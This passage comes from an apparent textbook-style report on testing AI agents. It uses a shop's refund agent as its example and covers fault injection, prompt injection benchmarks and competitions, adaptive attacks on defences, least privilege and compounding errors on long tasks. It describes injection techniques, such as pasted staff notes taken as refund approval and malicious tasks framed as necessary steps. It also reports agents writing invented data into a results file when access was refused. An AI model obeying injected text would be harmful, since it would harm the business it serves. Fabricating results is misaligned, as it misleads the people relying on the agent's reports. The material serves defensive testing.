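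Even with logs, the cause of a failure can be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues collected 250 records of agent runs covering ten types of fault and asked language models to name the fault in each. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 24.8% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. It was almost impossible to tell from a single record that a safety check had wrongly let a request through. Giving the model a fault-free run of the same task helped with some faults, most of all oversized replies, but not with failed safety checks. The record of a failed check shows an ordinary approval, so recognising the fault requires knowing the policy that the check should have enforced.

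### Recovering from an uncertain result

A fault can leave it unclear whether an agent's action took effect. If the payment tool's confirmation never arrives, retrying could pay the customer twice, but assuming the payment went through could leave the customer unpaid.

Xu studied this problem by interrupting an agent runtime (the software that carries out a model's tool calls) at chosen points. The runtime added alerts, updated support tickets and moved cases to their next stage. The target system kept a separate record of what had happened, so Xu could compare it with the runtime's own record. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the resulting counts were almost identical.

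Each of the three simpler versions of the runtime repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request. The full version labelled each action with an idempotency key so that the target system could recognise repeats, and it never repeated an action in these trials.

In a later set of trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never moved a case twice. The target allowed a move only from the expected stage, so it rejected the second request. A payment tool that refuses to refund an order already marked as refunded would similarly protect the shop from duplicate refunds.

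Xu switched off reconciliation, the step in which the runtime checks the target system to see whether an interrupted action took place. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had succeeded. With reconciliation switched on, it could do so every time. In the shop, the key would stop a second payment of €60, but the agent would still need to query the payment system before telling the customer that the money was on its way.

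Because of the protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only after saving evidence, so when Xu injected faults into that step, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. That may suit refunds, which staff can check by hand, better than a service that has to respond at once.

Xu used 96 model responses collected in advance from 24 cases and called no model during the trials. The results therefore apply only to the runtime. They do not cover a live planner rewording its second request so that the key no longer matches.

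### How an error reaches the model

The planner's next move also depends on how the harness presents the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models and three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call after a mistake in the request, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

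Normally, the error appears in the conversation as the tool's reply. In that format, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and described the error in the user's message instead, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary failures and to mistakes in the request.

However, the change made some models worse at stopping. With the error in the usual place, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of the errors it could not fix, but with the error in the earlier user message, it stopped after only 2%. The figure rose to 100% when the failed call was kept in the conversation and a new user message was added after it. The note had the same wording in both versions.

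Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. Loud/Quiet, which includes both visible errors and silently corrupted data, showed no measurable gain, even on the visible errors, possibly because it scores the final state of a long task, which a better decision at one step may not change.

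They also gave a coding agent six tasks in which the data service refused access. With the new arrangement, both models tested reported the problem every time. Without it, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a results file with invented data in 33%. For the other model, both figures were 50%.

These findings may help explain why agent frameworks seemed to matter in the MCP-Injector experiment, since frameworks differ in how they pass errors on. The same model might respond differently to the same fault in another harness, so a tester has to use the harness that the shop will deploy.

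The note added for temporary failures read, "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Following this advice is fine when looking up an order but dangerous when sending a payment. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting the note to calls that only read data or that the system can safely repeat. A test that scores only recovery could reward an agent for paying a customer twice, so the score also needs to count the payments.

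### Faults that nobody defined

An injector can test only the faults that someone thought to include. MCP-Injector's list leaves out truncated replies, the most damaging fault that AgentChaos injected into model output. It also leaves out changes to a tool's data format. Drawing faults from bug reports relies less on the tester's imagination, but bug reports under-represent silent faults. A fix that passes in *AgentCheck* has passed for one fault in one scenario, and the paper warns against treating this as a certificate of general robustness.

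Fault injection provides weaker evidence than a Byzantine fault tolerance proof, which covers anything that up to f components might do, because it tests only a sample of those behaviors. However, it tests the real agent, including its prompts and harness, where the proof's assumptions may not hold.

Some failures, such as the refund that includes tax twice, happen when no component is broken. Only the clean runs, with no injected faults, could reveal the overpayment.

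*AgentCheck* injects one fault at a time, but AgentChaos found that certain combinations, such as a truncated reply with a false reason for stopping, did far more damage than single faults. Combinations are also difficult to test because their number grows quickly. With twelve faults and a run of ten tool calls, there are 120 ways to inject one fault, 6,480 ways to inject two on different calls, and 207,360 ways to inject three. A tester could try all 120 single faults in an afternoon. If exactly one of the three-fault combinations causes a wrong payment, 10,000 tests chosen at random have about a 5% chance of finding it.

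## Adversarial inputs and the search for the worst case

If 10,000 random tests would probably miss a combination of faults, that combination is also unlikely to occur by chance. But a fraudster can search for a harmful input and learn from each failed attempt.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

Random tests estimate average damage. If D(x) is the damage in euros when the agent receives input x, the average is E[D(x)], taken over the inputs that occur in ordinary use. A security test concerns a different quantity:

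worst-case damage = max D(x), over every input x that an attacker can supply within a budget B

The budget covers the number of messages, the money and computing time, and the attacker's access to the system. An input can be a whole conversation, since the attacker can adapt each message to the last reply. Because a language model's output varies, D(x) is an average over repeated runs with the same input. If even one loss would be intolerable, the tester can instead use the largest loss that occurs more often than a chosen rate.

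Suppose the shop tests the refund agent on 10,000 past messages, and the agent handles 9,990 (99.9%) correctly. In all ten failures, the customer had pasted in an old email containing a note from a staff member, and the planner treated the note as approval for the new refund. At 1,000 requests a day, the shop makes one such mistake daily, which costs it about €60.

Then a fraudster discovers that pasted notes work and adds one to every message. The agent now fails on all of the fraudster's messages, although the 99.9% figure is still accurate for honest customers. With 200 orders of €300 each, the fraudster takes €60,000, as much as the shop would lose in 1,000 days of ordinary mistakes.

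### Prompt injection

The fraudster's trick is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows an attacker's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The planner receives the shop's policy and the customer's complaint in one input, so a complaint worded like a policy may influence the planner as a policy would.

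In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent, as the shop's customers do. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or the delivery note on an order. The attack may work without any action by the user, as with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data (cited in Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

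### Designing an injection test

The tester first decides which channels the attacker controls. A customer of the shop controls the message and any attached photograph, and may control part of the order record, such as the delivery note. A customer normally can't change the policy passage, but a cautious tester might include it in case someone breaks into the document store.

An agent that keeps notes between conversations can also be attacked through its memory. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, in which text that an agent saves today causes harm weeks later. A test that clears the memory after every run cannot detect such an attack.

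The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything about the model, including its internal calculations, from those who see only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs and those who see only the text it produces. Someone attacking a commercial model usually sees only the text. But security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out.

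The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The shop could lock an account after five suspicious messages, but a fraudster who rents the same model and builds a rough copy of the agent can practise without the shop noticing.

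Finally, the tester defines harm, preferably in a form that ordinary code can check. For the shop, harm might be a payment on an order that did not qualify, or one customer's address in a reply to another. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

### Success rate and damage

The most common measure in injection tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. It gives a harmless prank the same weight as a theft. Security teams usually also consider the size of the loss. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* applies the standard formula, risk = impact × likelihood, to agents. Impact depends mainly on which systems the agent can reach, while likelihood depends on the context, the model and the attacker.

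The table shows how a tester might weight four goals by severity and reversibility. The figures are invented, and the example agent's payment tool has no check.

| Attacker's goal | Success per attempt | Loss | Share recoverable | Net loss per success | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insulting reply | 30% | €2 | 0% | €2 | €0.60 |
| An undeserved refund to the original card | 5% | €60 | 50% | €30 | €1.50 |
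| A payment to a stranger's account | 0.5% | €600 | 0% | €600 | €3.00 |
| Another customer's file | 0.2% | €5,000 | 0% | €5,000 | €10.00 |

The attacker succeeds most often at producing insulting replies, which cost the shop least. A filter that stopped only those replies would cut the average success rate across the four goals from 8.9% to 1.4%, but would not protect the customer files. Since the attacker chooses the goal, the tester should report each goal's success rate separately and judge the system by the most damaging goal. The attacker's profit is a poor measure of damage, because a stolen file worth little to the thief may still cost the shop thousands.

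The recoverable share also depends on someone noticing the attack in time. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. A tester could therefore record whether the agent's final message reveals the harm, and assume the shop will recover less when it does not.

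### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo in 2024, and researchers still use it widely. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has user tasks, attacker goals and marked places where the tester can insert malicious text. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 144 test cases for the bank and 629 across all four settings.

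AgentDojo reports three results:

- The share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- The share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

A defence has to do well on all three, since an agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure and useless.

The 2024 models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding an injection detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often tried the malicious task but failed to complete it. Attacks seldom achieved the most sensitive goals, such as emailing a security code, so the average success rate overstates how often the most severe attacks succeeded.

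AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Testers can also give the agent each malicious task as an ordinary request to check whether it can do the task at all. Otherwise, they could mistake an agent's inability to do the task for resistance to the attack.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which adds longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. An agent could resist every injection by ignoring all instructions in the documents it reads, but it would also miss the helpful ones. The refund agent could not work that way because it has to follow the policy passage it retrieves.

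### A public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a much larger search by human attackers. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and participants saw the results of their attempts immediately. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model repeatedly showed every type of forbidden behaviour tested.

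Attacks succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts but 12.7% of user sessions, so anyone comparing two injection tests has to check what each one counted. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Some settings may have been easier than others, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the shop should be at least as careful with delivery notes and retrieved documents as with the customer's message.

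The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that were not used in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attempts most models came close to 100%.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on the others too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. This is another reason not to assume that a planner and its checker fail independently. The competition also showed little relationship between a model's capability and its resistance, so switching to a more capable model can't be relied on to fix the problem.

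### Adaptive attacks

Testing a defence against a fixed collection of attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks, and its designer may have built it with them in mind. A real attacker can study the defence and look for a way round it. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defence and revises until it works or the budget runs out.

Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

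The general method is a loop. The attacker proposes several texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the most promising and uses them to propose the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
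- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the best attacks so far and keeps the improvements.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them in an online competition, used their own ingenuity.

Two defences show how misleading a fixed test can be. Spotlighting marks parts of the input with special symbols so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences with evolutionary search. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a necessary step towards the user's request, so repeating the request did not help.

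Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort it would take to break them. A fraudster trying to get a €60 kettle may not spend days searching for an attack. The tester's budget should therefore reflect what a successful attack is worth, including the chance to reuse or sell it. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone. Several defences together might be harder to break, but the shop would have to measure that, since one attack may get past all of them.

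### Injection results in recent system cards

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major model. Some cards now give prompt injection results by number of attempts. The table gives figures for five of Anthropic's Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, the Mythos Preview figures from *Section 8*, an online summary of its card, and the last two models' figures from a later report by The Decoder.

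| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Mythos Preview | Indirect injection | About 0.1% | 4.8% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | – | 2.0% after 15 |

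If the attempts in the Opus 4.5 test had been independent, a 4.7% success rate for one attempt would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where inputs vary in difficulty. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate after 100 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

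The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, it failed 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards lowered that figure only to 57.1%. A good score for a coding agent is therefore poor evidence about an agent that reads customers' messages.

Models have become much better at resisting injection attacks in web browsing. Attackers breached Opus 4.6 in 80% of 148 browser environments and Mythos Preview in one. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

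In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to Cross. About one in 35 indirect injection tests therefore failed. A single score does not show how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts, and scores from different developers may not be comparable. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's score for the earlier GPT-5.5 measured resistance to known attacks on one type of system, while Anthropic's browser figures came from tests with an adaptive attacker.

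### Why a failed search sets no limit

Suppose a team of testers attacks the refund agent for a month, and the worst they achieve is one undeserved refund of €60. They have proved that the worst-case damage is at least €60, but it could be higher, because an input they never tried might do more. Further attacks raise this lower bound only if they do more damage.

The agent cannot be tested on every possible input. The code that counts ten votes has only 59,049 possible inputs, but the agent can receive 10²⁰⁰ different 50-word messages drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Random tests that find no failures can support some confidence about ordinary messages, but an attacker does not choose messages at random.

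A failed search is also weaker evidence that an agent is secure when the attackers are less skilled. Spotlighting worked almost perfectly against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so a tester who stopped there would have overestimated it. To check how good a search is, a tester can plant a known weakness in a copy of the agent and see whether the attackers find it. If they don't, the search is too weak, but even a search that finds it could miss other weaknesses.

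### Least privilege

An upper bound has to come from the system's design. The oldest way to get one is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. *CARI* (2026) lists two systems that apply related ideas to agents. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments.

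Suppose the shop has 20,000 orders that are still within the refund period, worth €60 each on average. If the planner can pay any amount to any account, an attacker who controls it can empty the shop's bank account. The shop can lower the limit in three steps:

1. The payment tool refunds each order only once, only to the original card and never for more than the original charge. The most the shop can lose through refunds is now €1.2 million.
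2. The tool accepts only orders belonging to the customer who is logged in. A customer whose only order is a €60 kettle can now take at most €60.
3. The tool stops automatic refunds at €3,000 a day and sends the rest to staff. The fraudster with 200 orders of €300 can now take at most €3,000 a day, instead of €60,000 at once.

These limits are checks in ordinary code, so they hold whatever the planner does, as long as the payment tool, the order records and the login system work correctly.

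The limits can also delay refunds. On a busy day after Christmas, honest customers may use up the €3,000, and those who come later have to wait for a member of staff. An attacker could use it up on purpose to delay everyone else's refunds.

A limit on the payment tool does not stop the planner from using another tool to email a customer's file to a stranger. Chu also warns that harm can arise from a combination of actions that are each permitted, such as looking up a record and then replying to a message. Every tool that can cause serious harm therefore needs its own limit, and so do harmful combinations of tools.

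### Separating untrusted text from control

Least privilege limits the damage from an agent that an attacker has taken over. Another approach prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. In the shop, a design of this kind might work as follows:

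1. The planner sees only the shop's own instructions and writes a fixed plan: get the order number and reason, fetch the order, apply the policy, then pay or refer the case to staff.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the customer's message and fills in the order number and the reason.
3. Ordinary code carries out the plan and labels every value with its source.
4. Before each payment, the code checks the labels. For example, the destination card must come from the order record, never from the message.

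The second model may still follow instructions injected into the customer's message, but it can only return a wrong order number or reason in the two fields. The message cannot add a step to the plan or redirect the money.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for a programming language built around such labels. In general terms, if two runs have the same trusted inputs and differ only in their untrusted inputs, their trusted results must be the same. Because language models produce varying outputs, the theorem requires the probabilities of the results to match, rather than the results of any single pair of runs. One version holds even when the attacker chooses every untrusted input, which testing could not establish.

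The theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning it ignores information an attacker could learn from whether the program finishes. It also requires the labels to be correct. If a fraudster's delivery note carries a trusted label because it sits in the order record, the guarantee does not apply to it.

### Costs and gaps of separation

Garby and Gordon report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the usefulness of its agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks. This suggests that much of the loss in usefulness comes from the particular design and may shrink as designs improve. In 1,296 attacked runs, their agent resisted all but two attacks. The theorem does not rule out such cases, because it concerns the flow of information, while the benchmark measures whether the attacker got what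 they wanted.

Some tasks also require the agent to choose its steps as it goes, which a fixed plan prevents. Suppose a customer asks the agent to follow the manufacturer's repair guide before deciding on a refund. The planner cannot write those steps without reading the guide, which comes from outside the shop. The developer can let the guide influence the plan and accept some risk, or pass such requests to staff.

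Separation was also designed for the situation in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, where the user's request is trusted and the attack arrives in other content, such as an email or a web page. In the shop, the customer is both the user and the possible attacker, so the plan has to come from the shop itself.

Even then, a customer can falsely claim that a working kettle arrived broken. The message contains no hidden instruction, every label is correct, and the agent follows its plan exactly. To catch the lie, the shop needs evidence about the kettle, which it could get by asking for the kettle back before paying. Without that evidence, the payment tool's limits still cap the loss at €60.

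## How small errors accumulate over a long task

An agent can fail even when every customer is honest and every tool works, because each step carries a small chance of a mistake and a long task has many steps.

Suppose the shop asks its agent to reconcile the month's 100 refunds with the card company's statement. The agent adds each refund to a running total and sends the final total to the accountant. If it misreads one amount, every later total is wrong.

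### The product rule

The per-step error rate, e, is the chance that one step goes wrong. If a task has n steps, the chance of completing it without a mistake is

P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 runs. Engineers call this compounding Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who studied the reliability of missiles in the 1950s. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

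The rule assumes that any error ruins the task, that steps fail independently, and that the error rate stays the same throughout. None of these assumptions holds exactly for agents.

### Detection and repair

An error does not ruin the task if the agent or a checker catches it in time. Let d be the share of errors that the system detects, and r the share of detected errors that it repairs. The error rate that remains is e(1 − dr), and the formula becomes

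P = (1 − e(1 − dr))^n

The table applies it to 100 steps with an error rate of 1%.

| Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Errors left per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1% | 37% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.55% | 58% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 100% | 0.01% | 99% |

Catching and fixing nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. But checks can also introduce errors. If a check wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and one in ten of the resulting unnecessary repairs causes a new mistake, the per-step error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points and the 90% in the third row falls to 74%.

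The repair also has to come before the error causes something irreversible. The agent can correct a running total at any time before it sends the report, but it cannot recall a payment.

### Time horizons and half-lives

A tester needs tasks of many lengths to measure how real agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the success rate from this time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

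Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of the product rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. This version assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

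This model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5, released later in 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). To cut GPT-5's failures from one in two to one in five, a user would have had to choose tasks less than a fifth as long.

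Agents have improved greatly since then, and METR's tasks can no longer measure the best of them precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One reason is that few of the tasks are long enough. Of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

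The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed their growth rate.

Success on METR's tasks may also be a poor predictor of success on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google reported for internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons to vary widely between kinds of work. The shop should therefore measure how well its agents do on its own tasks instead of relying on a published horizon.

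### Hard tasks and unlucky steps

An 80% horizon of 25 minutes describes average success across tasks of about that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task can help only with the last group.

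*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt, but only 25% in all of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent and every task had the same chance of success, it would have completed about 2% of the tasks eight times in a row.

Differences in difficulty also change how success declines with task length. Suppose half of the shop's months are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the agent gets through 100 steps 53% of the time, compared with 37% under the product rule. It gets through 200 steps 42% of the time, whereas squaring 53% gives 28%. The agent's error rate never changes within a month, but because most of the long runs that succeed are from easy months, it can seem to become more careful as it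 goes on.

This effect complicates a revision that Ord made in February 2026. After seeing a new analysis of METR's data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. The new analysis used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1, and rises if k is more than 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

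Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that even a precisely measured Weibull curve with k below 1 cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same curve. In one simulation, every task had a constant rate but some tasks were harder than others, and the fitted k was 0.53. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

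The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies one of about half a minute. Ord reports that the curve METR uses gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the fitted Weibull curve does, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

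### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao also used repeated runs in METR's data to check whether the failure rate changes during a task. Zhao found no evidence that the rate falls, and found evidence that it rises for some leading models. But that analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, so Zhao tested a similar assumption directly.

Zhao tested models on chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, received 100 such chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got all of those shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and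 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

The longer lists accounted for most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) to Qwen3-8B's input, far fewer than is usually associated with long-context problems. The models also wrote longer answers, so the experiment could not separate the effect of searching a longer list from the effect of writing more.

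Errors also became more frequent within a run. In the 48-step chains, the share of runs that were correct to the end was about 50 percentage points lower than the first 24 steps would predict if each chain had a steady failure rate. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct number, the error rate returned to the level of a short chain. Zhao tested two small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the shop's agent. Still, the rise in errors is a reason not to put an error rate measured on short tasks into the formula for long ones.

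A model's own mistakes can also make it less accurate on later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on looking up numbers in a supplied list and keeping a running sum, much like the agent with the shop's refunds. The researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model became, and larger models had the same problem. Accuracy also fell as the task got longer when the history contained no mistakes, so length had a separate effect.

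Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, largely avoided the first effect. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy on the later turn stayed about the same however many earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in one turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000. But it does not remove the effect of length, which appeared in both of Zhao's models even though they were reasoning models.

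The basic product rule covers only runs with no mistakes, so what happens after a mistake doesn't affect it. The corrected formula assumes that the agent continues normally after a repair. But if the agent corrects the total and the wrong figures stay in the conversation, a model without reasoning may make more errors from then on. It is safer for the harness to start a new conversation from the last verified total.

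### How the decline varies with the kind of work

Khanal and colleagues measured the decline on more ordinary work. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, and the models completed 23,392 runs in total.

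The main score gives partial credit for each subtask, weighted by its importance. In software engineering, it fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

The time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. For example, a person may need an hour to read a long document that an agent can read in one tool call. Khanal and colleagues found that human time and the number of tool calls can differ considerably between kinds of work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports something similar in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI agents, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range.

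Partial credit also shows that work with one error can still be useful. If the agent reconciles 99 refunds and reports that it could not match the last one, the accountant can finish the job in a minute. A wrong total with no explanation is much less useful, even if the agent handled 99 refunds correctly.

One of the harnesses gave the agents a memory of earlier events. For each of the ten models, this either lowered the scores on long tasks or made no difference. A possible reason is that a mistake saved in memory keeps returning to the model's input.

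Khanal and colleagues also reported that the most capable models had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. They detected meltdowns by looking for a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent used over five calls. That measure is questionable because it misses an agent stuck repeating one call and may flag a capable agent that has good reasons to use several tools in a row. They set the thresholds using human-labelled runs, which helps, but the figure may partly reflect more ambitious strategies.

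The kinds of error change with length as well. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining separate tasks. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude models, bad plans and forgotten constraints accounted for a growing share of failures as tasks got longer. They measured length as the fewest actions that could complete the task, so an agent's repeated actions did not add to it. A language model assigned the causes of failure and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs. A short test may contain almost none of these errors, because the agent has little to plan or remember.

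### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how far error correction can extend a chain of steps. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Even an error rate of 0.1% per move would leave practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

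Their system handled each move separately:

1. The harness starts a new model call containing only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move.
2. The model returns a move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the answer if it is unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
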